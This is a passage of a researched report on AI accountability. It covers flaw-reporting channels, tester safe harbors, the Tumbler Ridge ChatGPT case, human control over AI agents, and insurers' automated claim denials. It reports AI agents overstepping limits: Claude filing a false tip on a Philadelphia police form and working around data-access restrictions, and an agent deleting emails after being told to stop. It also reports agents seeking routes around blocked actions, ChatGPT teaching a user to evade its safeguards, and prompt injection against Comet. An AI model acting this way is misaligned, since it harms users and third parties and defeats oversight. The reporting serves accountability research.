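Flaw reports are more likely to fall outside that scope, and the flaws they describe are harder to reproduce. Ordinary software often fails every time someone repeats the same steps, but a model might give a dangerous answer in only 3% of attempts. An engineer who tried the reported prompt 20 times would have a 54% chance (0.97^20) of never seeing the fault. Fixing it may require more training, which can change the model's behaviour in other ways.

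Some flaws never reach the company. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people auditing AI systems left out valid findings because writing reports was tedious. The reports they did write varied greatly in structure and detail. The paper proposes AI agents that flag suspicious answers for a person to confirm or dismiss, and that group finished reports by type of failure. Grouping could help with rare faults, because 20 vague complaints about the same behaviour are more convincing than one.

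*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) is based on interviews with users of companion chatbots, which people treat as friends or partners. A few participants said that when they tried to report harmful experiences, they were deflected, blamed or ignored. One said their complaint was dismissed through the support channels, on the community forum and when they contacted the developer directly. These few accounts can't show how common such responses are.

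### Twenty reports and one reply

In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested how often OpenAI answers user reports. They set up a ChatGPT account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with GPT-5, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. They sometimes told the chatbot that the material was for a presentation. It produced fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets. The researchers reported the 20 most harmful responses separately through OpenAI's web form, then checked the girl's inbox for replies for two weeks.

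OpenAI replied once, after seven days. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the reply did not identify which report it concerned, address the harmful answer or offer any next step.

One reply to 20 reports is a poor result, but the sample is small. It would be consistent with a true reply rate as high as about 25% even if the reports were independent, and they weren't. They all came from one account on one day, and OpenAI may have treated them as a single case. CCDH measured replies, which don't show whether anyone read or acted on the other 19 reports. It tested only ChatGPT, so other companies may do better or worse.

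OpenAI had already been publicly warned about such answers in August 2025, when CCDH published a similar test of GPT-4o in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, examines what OpenAI did next. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks and would help them think through personal problems instead of answering directly. But the study's case record is based on a news article that linked these changes to wider criticism of the chatbot, not to the CCDH test. The longer-term improvements in the record were only announcements. When CCDH tested the newer model in September, it still got harmful answers.

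OpenAI's figures cover many more reports. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires the company to publish data on how it handles users' reports, including the median time it takes to act. According to the cover letter, OpenAI calculates the figure for a category as the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory received. This could make the times for broad categories misleading. For example, if one subcategory has 1,000 reports and a median of 90 hours, another has ten reports and a median of two hours, and a third has five reports and a median of one hour, the published figure for the category would be two hours, although about half of all the reports took longer than 90 hours.

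Even an accurate median would show only how quickly OpenAI acted, not whether ChatGPT stopped giving similar answers. The European Commission may soon learn more. It was already considering stricter supervision of ChatGPT when CCDH's results came out in October 2025, according to *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025). It went ahead in August 2026 and classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first standalone AI service the Commission supervises directly under the Digital Services Act.

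### Which reporting channels companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares more companies, though only on what they disclose. Wan and colleagues used seven of its 100 indicators to score how the 13 developers monitor their models after release. A developer could earn a point for each of the following:

- a public bug bounty that covers the model
- a clear process for outsiders to report the model's weaknesses or flaws
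- a published policy on legal action against outsiders who test in good faith
- disclosure of major security incidents
- disclosure of misuse incidents
- coordination with government bodies on evaluation
- a way for users to send feedback, with a summary of the main kinds of feedback

The average score was 43%. IBM got all seven points, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got six. AI21 Labs and OpenAI got five, Amazon and Anthropic four, Google and Mistral three, and Meta two. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI got none. A company can score zero even if its chatbot has a report button, because the feedback indicator also requires a summary of what users reported.

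Anthropic got full marks for third-party reporting in the White House study but missed the bug bounty point in the Index. These results can both be right, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for running a bounty that covers AI, while the Index also required enough public detail about it. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic did not disclose some of its bounty's key terms, while OpenAI described its own programme at length. The bug bounty indicator was the only one of the seven on which the two companies differed.

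Because the terms are missing, a researcher may not know which faults qualify or what the company allows people to do to find them, and could spend weeks on a report that the company rejects.

IBM's scores differ even more, from zero for third-party reporting in the White House study to full marks on the Index's monitoring indicators. The White House study stopped at the end of 2024, and IBM wrote its report for the Index in 2025. IBM may have started new programmes in between, or described ones it already had. A company could earn all seven points and still take a year to fix a reported flaw.

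### The case for protecting outside testers

Several of these indicators draw on two papers by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. (Longpre also worked on the Index.) *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues that companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research because they forbid some of the things testers have to do. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, for example, a tester has to ask it to. The tester then risks losing the account or even being sued, and some people will decide that the research isn't worth it.

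Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor protects their accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbor may matter more in practice, since a company can close an account in seconds without going to court. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), for example, lists "attempts to circumvent our safeguards" among the uses the company may prohibit, and says the company aims to revoke access immediately after a bannable offence.

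Their second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for sending a report to everyone it might affect. The shared system makes sense because a trick that works on one chatbot often works on others, and few people will report the same flaw separately to six companies.

Companies have some reason to hesitate about safe harbors. A researcher and someone who wants a weapon can send messages that look identical when they try to get a chatbot to explain how to make one. If claiming good faith were enough for protection, any banned user could do it. A company can reduce this problem by protecting only people who promptly report what they find and don't publish usable instructions, because few attackers would send the company a report. But its filters will still flag some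 testers before they can report, so it also needs a working appeals process. OpenAI says that users can appeal enforcement decisions and that a person reviews appeals against account closures.

A company can sign the EU code of practice, which includes a safe harbor, without telling testers what protection they have. xAI signed the relevant chapter but earned no point for a safe harbor on the Index, though it may have published a policy since then.

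### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account, but O'Leary wrote that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

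The filter therefore worked, and people reviewed the account. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, that its staff had considered a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some of them wanted to contact the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson, a law firm, represents victims suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in this version of events, though the reporting is the Journal's.

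Who made the final decision is still in dispute. As Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), people present at the shooting filed 30 complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations and policy team overruled them. One complaint makes part of this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but may not yet be able to prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part. Neither account has been tested in court.

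There is a serious argument for a high threshold for police referrals. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company's filters flag 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and that five of these belong to people planning an attack. If reviewers refer four of the five and wrongly refer only 2% of the others, the police will get 204 referrals, 200 of them about people who weren't planning an attack. Some may be novelists or angry teenagers, and a visit from armed police could do them real harm. Many people also tell ChatGPT things they would never say if they thought the police might read them.

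OpenAI's later judgement suggests that its threshold was too high in this case. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the same account today, it would refer it to the police under its new criteria. The company had made the criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing all of the target, method and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now also help assess difficult cases. A referral would have given the police about eight months to investigate before the attack, though it might not have prevented it.

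OpenAI may also have missed a second chance. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in experts to help refine its criteria "several months" earlier, which was probably before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. If the new criteria were already in force, OpenAI might have found this account before February by reviewing its earlier bans for violence.

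After the ban, the attacker kept using ChatGPT through a second account, even though OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who come back. OpenAI discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist who obtained some of the attacker's conversations found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. If so, the model also had a serious flaw that an outside tester might have reported.

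### What OpenAI changed

In the letter, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, periodic checks of the filters' thresholds, and transparency about OpenAI's reports to law enforcement. The German broadcaster DW reported that Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. In April, OpenAI described a process with more steps than the one in O'Leary's letter. Under this process, trained staff assess each flagged account in context, pass the most worrying cases on for deeper investigation using structured criteria, and notify the police if the risk to others is imminent and credible.

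Outsiders can't tell how well the process works, though it sounds sensible. The headline figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for January to June 2026 include 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. They do not include the number of users whom OpenAI referred to the police over possible violence. With that number, outsiders could tell whether the more flexible criteria had led to more referrals, but not whether the referrals were right.

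American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but OpenAI made its own rules for reporting threats of violence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that cases like this show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He said the only people looking at the safety systems were "the same people who make money from it".

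At least one regulator, British Columbia's privacy commissioner, has sought information from OpenAI about its policies and practices and about the attacker's conversations. The commissioner first asked in February. As The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), the commissioner's office says that OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the documents. By the end of October OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation concerns the use of personal information and whether ChatGPT's answers could have influenced the attacker's behaviour, so even if OpenAI loses, the documents may not show who decided against telling the police.

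## Human control over thirty AI agents on the market

A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. An AI agent can delete files or pay the wrong person itself, and the money may be gone by the time the user reports the fault. Users therefore need some control over an agent while it works.

Products offer four main controls. With approval requests, the agent pauses before a step, such as a payment, and continues only if the user agrees. Live viewing lets the user watch the agent click and type. A stop button pauses or ends the task, and a record of the agent's actions lets the user check them later.

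Each of these controls has weaknesses. Approval requests interrupt people, who may stop reading them. Live viewing and the stop button help only a user who is at the screen and notices a mistake in time. A record doesn't prevent mistakes by itself, but it may be the only way to find out what happened while the user was away.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much these controls matter depends on how much the agent does alone. Feng and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which names each level after the user's role:

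| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission |
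| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

Suppose a user wants a train from Paris to Lyon on Friday for less than €80. At level 2, the user has several chances to catch a mistake. The agent might list three trains. The user sees that the cheapest arrives too late, picks another, corrects the date the agent has entered, and takes over to type in the card number.

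A user types one sentence asking a level 5 agent to book a train, then goes to lunch. The agent chooses a train, buys the non-refundable ticket because it is cheaper, and pays with a saved card. If it has booked the wrong Friday, the user finds out from the confirmation email. The user could have stopped the agent at any time but wasn't watching. A level 4 agent would have asked for approval once, just before paying, and the user would have caught the error by reading the date in the request.

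The level 2 user also spends so long on the booking that the agent saves little time. For low-stakes tasks that are easy to undo, a high level of autonomy may be sensible. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies that build their own agents, uses the same scale and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

### Thirty products at the end of 2025

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the broadest survey of these controls, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, using what was public by 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that could work with little supervision and had either many users or a large or prominent developer. Twelve of the 30 are chat products, five work mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 are platforms on which businesses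 set up their own agents.

Seven researchers filled in the 1,350 entries, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They had to settle disagreements on only 37. They wrote "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they had confirmed that something was missing. The study of the White House commitments gave a zero in both cases.

Their counts for the four controls are as follows:

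| Control | What the researchers found | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Required for sensitive operations, such as editing files or running commands | 3 developer tools |
| Approval | Required only for high-risk steps, such as logins and payments | 4 browser agents |
| Live viewing | A "watch mode" for critical actions | 5 |
| Stopping | A documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| Stopping | No documented way to stop, although the agent runs autonomously | 4 |
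| Record | A detailed trace of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Record | A summary of the reasoning, without a detailed trace | 6 |
| Usage monitoring | None, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |

The four autonomous products with no documented stop option are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and n8n. Each may have a stop option that its developer never described, but a user whose agent is sending wrong invoices needs to find it quickly. Some business platforms let a customer stop an agent only by stopping every agent at once or withdrawing the whole deployment. A company might well hesitate to do that over one faulty agent if it would also shut down customer service.

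A notice about usage limits is a poor substitute for a record of what the agent did, since it only shows users that they have used up their allowance. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

Autonomy varied by type of product. Chat products mostly ran at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Once a task had begun, users of Perplexity's Comet and of Browser Use could not take part in it or easily steer the agent until it finished. On business platforms, people set up the agents at level 1 or 2, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5. On six platforms, an event such as a new email could start an agent with no human involvement during the task. Live viewing is of little use there because people don't know when to watch.

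The Index is seriously limited as evidence about control because its researchers did not test the controls. They opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but they did not check whether pressing "stop" actually stopped the agent. Agents do not always stop when told to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting real emails without confirming and continued after the researcher told it to stop.

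The researchers gave developers four weeks to respond. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23% replied, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Some of the gaps may therefore be mistakes that a company could easily have corrected.

### Testing the agent or only the model inside it

Most agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but another company often adds the software that lets the model browse, remember things and use other programs. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent. In a prompt injection attack, for example, somebody hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Testers have to attack the whole product to find such faults.

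Few developers have published evidence that they do this. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products and no information on third-party testing for 23. They found system cards about the agent itself, rather than its model, for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not appear by name in the AI Agent Index's list of 30 products. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), Staufer said many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

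The products look better on reporting by outsiders. Eighteen of the thirty have a bug bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities. But if an agent spends too much money because it misunderstood its instructions, that may not count as a vulnerability.

Across eight safety topics, such as guardrails, outside testing and known incidents, information was missing for 66% of entries on business platforms, 60% on browser agents and 44% on chat products. Business platforms tended to publish certificates of compliance with security and privacy standards instead. These certificates are useful to a customer worried about leaked data, but a platform can hold them all even if no one has checked whether its agents obey instructions hidden in an email.

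Some of these companies may have tested their agents privately. Still, it is odd that nine products had published ability scores, often without any safety results. The same pattern appeared in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues examined one product of each type in detail. As of December 2025, the three compared as follows:

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
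|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Web tasks, started from a chat | Web tasks inside a browser | Work on a company's customer records and databases |
| Autonomy | Levels 2–4 | Levels 4–5 | Levels 1–3 during setup, level 5 when an event starts the agent |
| Approval | Needed for sensitive steps such as checkout | None after the task begins | On by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
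| Containment | A virtual computer with limited network access | None found beyond defences against prompt injection | Mostly limited to the company's own tools |
| Published safety tests | A system card for the agent | None found | An outside security test, without its method or results |

ChatGPT Agent and Comet do similar work, but ChatGPT Agent gives the user a chance to object before it completes a purchase, and Comet does not. In 2025, security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could make Comet carry out commands, and that specially written web addresses could extract data from services the user had connected. Approval requests would not have removed these weaknesses, but they might have alerted some users before the damage was done.

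ChatGPT Agent is also the only product in the Index that cryptographically signs its requests to websites. A website can check the signature to confirm that a request came from the agent, so people other than the user also have a kind of record. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

Breeze is harder to judge because the customer makes many of the important decisions. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but a customer can set one up to run without approval whenever a record changes, and HubSpot can't foresee every use. Customers also can't inspect the OpenAI model that Breeze runs on. The limits on what Breeze can access are a safeguard, but a faulty agent could still do considerable damage to a company's customer records.

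ChatGPT Agent had the best-documented controls of the three. OpenAI has an advantage because it makes the model, its surrounding software and the virtual computer, while most other developers buy at least one of these from another company. But users can ask a harmless question or request a purchase in the same chat window, so they may not expect a request to have consequences outside the chat.

### How often people read approval requests

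The Index counted approval steps, but a step does little if users click "yes" without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and users developed "approval fatigue" and stopped paying close attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans when the agent presented a whole plan instead. Because most commands are safe, the 97% alone is weak evidence of how well users check them. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

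The testers were working in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain that decline, but it can't explain why they refused so few near the start.

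Part of the reason may be that the requests are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some cases involving both. For instance, a request may show a short command that runs a script but not what the script will delete. Because all 290 reports involved damage, they can't show how often approval works.

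In Yan's experiment, 113 participants with no professional background in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second had an automated reviewer check the actions, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

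Judging from Yan's counts, the group with rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. Those who decided on every action blocked 20 percentage points more, or about 60%. That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, more than a third of them unwanted, so they had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long series of routine ones, which is probably closer to daily use.

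The rules failed mainly because participants put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. A company that lets users write their own rules could fairly claim to give them more control, but the participants who wrote rules in this experiment ended up with less protection.

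Anthropic has since largely stopped relying on individual approvals. On 14 August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans for individuals and teams, and in late October it extended this to most Claude apps. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action, lets safe ones through and blocks risky ones. The description of Claude Code's approval step in an index dated December 2025 is therefore out of date.

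There is a good case for the change. The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. People caught only six of those it missed, so requiring both kinds of review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic also had Apollo Research attack the check, made changes in response, and had Apollo attack it again with examples Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. This is a rare published example of outside testers finding faults in an agent's safeguards and then confirming that the fixes helped.

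Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits when its agents work longer without interruption. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these sessions were not a random sample, a model graded them, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer did slightly worse than people who judged each action themselves. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to systems their business depends on.

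Another worry is that an agent may look for a way around a refusal. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, but the agent tried another route, and the participant could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. In auto mode, Claude is similarly designed to look for a safer method when the check blocks an action. The check also reviews the new attempt, and the product returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

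Users can approve fewer of an agent's actions and still oversee it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but also interrupted it more often when something seemed wrong. Watching the agent live, with a stop button, may be a better use of their limited attention than answering hundreds of approval requests, but it doesn't help when an agent runs overnight and no one is watching.

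### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude, with nobody intervening, took actions on real websites and systems that it should not have taken. For example, it submitted sensitive forms and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

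These cases arose in Anthropic's evaluations and internal work, so they don't show how often customers' agents behave this way. They are more useful as evidence about detection. Anthropic built the agent, had access to the records and employs people to look for this behaviour, so it should be more likely than almost any customer to notice it.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the site's form, suggesting that it might have information about a case. The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic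 AI*, 2026).

The delay includes the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and any time it then took to report it. Requiring approval before each form submission could have prevented the tip, if somebody had read the request. Anthropic was able to reconstruct the event from a record, but only long after the agent had submitted the form. The harm was small largely because the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

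In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a separate incident that was also discovered late. It happened in January, but the company found it only in August because its first search of its records had missed it. Agents produce far more records than people can read, so companies increasingly use other AI systems to search them, and whatever those searches miss may stay hidden for months.

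In response to its findings, Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic notified every government agency involved, but told the Philadelphia police only two days before the report came out.

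## Doctors' sign-off on automated insurance denials

People who approve an AI agent's actions are usually protecting their own files and money, but in American health insurance the reviewer is a doctor who works for the insurer, and carelessly approving a denial can harm the patient. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Insurers record how many cases each doctor handles, and patients can appeal, so outsiders have some evidence of whether the doctors actually review the claims.

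### From software to doctor to appeal

An insurer can refuse to pay before, during or after treatment. It may require the patient's doctor to ask permission beforehand, which is called prior authorization. It may review a long stay in a nursing facility or rehabilitation hospital while the patient is still there. Or it may reject the bill afterwards.

In each case, software or junior staff can approve simple requests. Traditionally, a nurse screens the rest and passes doubtful ones to the insurer's own doctor, called a medical director. The medical director is supposed to read the patient's records, check the coverage policy and decide. Patients can appeal a denial to the insurer, and some plans allow a further appeal to an outside doctor.

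Former executives told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that this process can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars per denial. Paying the bill for a cheap blood test without looking at it often cost less.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system that made it cheaper for Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, to deny claims. The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it will cover each one. Software compares the codes on a bill with the list and flags any mismatch for denial. Former employees said that medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

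Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each, which is still little time to read a medical record, would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If the director had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, each claim would have received about ten seconds. This also suggests that reviews were very brief, and it doesn't rely on the 1.2-second average.

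Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He defended it as an inexpensive way to turn down claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and said that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. According to a 2014 company presentation, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. By adding the test to the list, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per rejected claim. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

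Cigna rejected the story as "riddled with factual errors". It says PxDx is "simple sorting technology" that involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning and covers only about 50 low-cost procedures. According to Cigna, the review comes after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The company also says that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and that a doctor can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code.

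Most of Cigna's statement is compatible with ProPublica's account. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6% of claims, the software approved about 4.7 million in the same two months, which is convenient for patients and doctors. Cigna is also right that matching codes against a list is far from machine learning, although most programmers would call it an algorithm. But whatever the software is called, Cigna's statement about whether doctors reviewed the denials conflicts with its own records and with the account of the man who designed the system. Cigna declined to answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

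A slower review can still reach the wrong decision. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found that the test had been justified.

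Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. California rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims, and *AI lawsuits spread to health* (Axios, 2023) described the central issue as whether an algorithm can do that review or a person must. Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

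### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth has higher stakes because it concerns frail people who were still receiving care. They had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages their care after they leave hospital, using a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

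Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, also points to internal naviHealth documents, first reported by the health news site STAT. They set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Even then, it would leave staff little room to disagree with the tool.

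UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest answer in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, deal with patients and facilities. They can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all of them doctors, decides the case individually under Medicare's criteria. The company says these doctors do not rely on nH Predict, and that the tool is meant to help families and staff plan for the patient's discharge.

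But the same document says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay. The tool can therefore influence a denial by affecting when a doctor judges the case, even if the doctor judges it honestly and never sees the projection. A coordinator with a target to meet has a reason to schedule the review near the projected date and to refer the case to a doctor if the records leave any doubt. UnitedHealth says coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the schedule. The coordinators' performance records would be the best way to find out how free they were to do so.

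The plaintiffs may soon see some of those records. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and what its internal AI Review Board did about the tool. It does not have to hand over the source code.

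No court has decided whether the allegations are true. UnitedHealth Group denied almost all of them again in September, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The court also hasn't decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. On 1 September the court pushed back one deadline by a month and told both sides to propose extensions to others, so the trial may well be delayed (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

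### Why 90% of appeals is not 90% of denials

The best-known number in the case is a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The complaint bases it on appeals, alleging that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of them won. If both figures are right, about 0.18% of denials were reversed. The appeals provide almost no evidence about the other 99.8% of denials, because people who appeal are likely to have stronger cases, or more determined families, than people who don't.

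The 0.2% is doubtful too. PBS News Hour gives the same figure for more than 49 million denials by American health insurers in 2021, so it may describe insurance in general rather than this tool. Appeals are much more common when insurers deny admission to a nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers such denials by 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of them, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

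Multiplying the share of denials that were appealed by the share of appeals that succeeded gives 17% of all denials reversed. Nobody reconsidered the 82% that went unchallenged. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate was somewhere between about 17%, if all the unchallenged denials were correct, and about 99%, if all of them were wrong. We can't tell where in that range it falls from the reversal rate alone. Some reversals may also reflect documents that arrived only with the appeal, rather than a mistake in the original decision.

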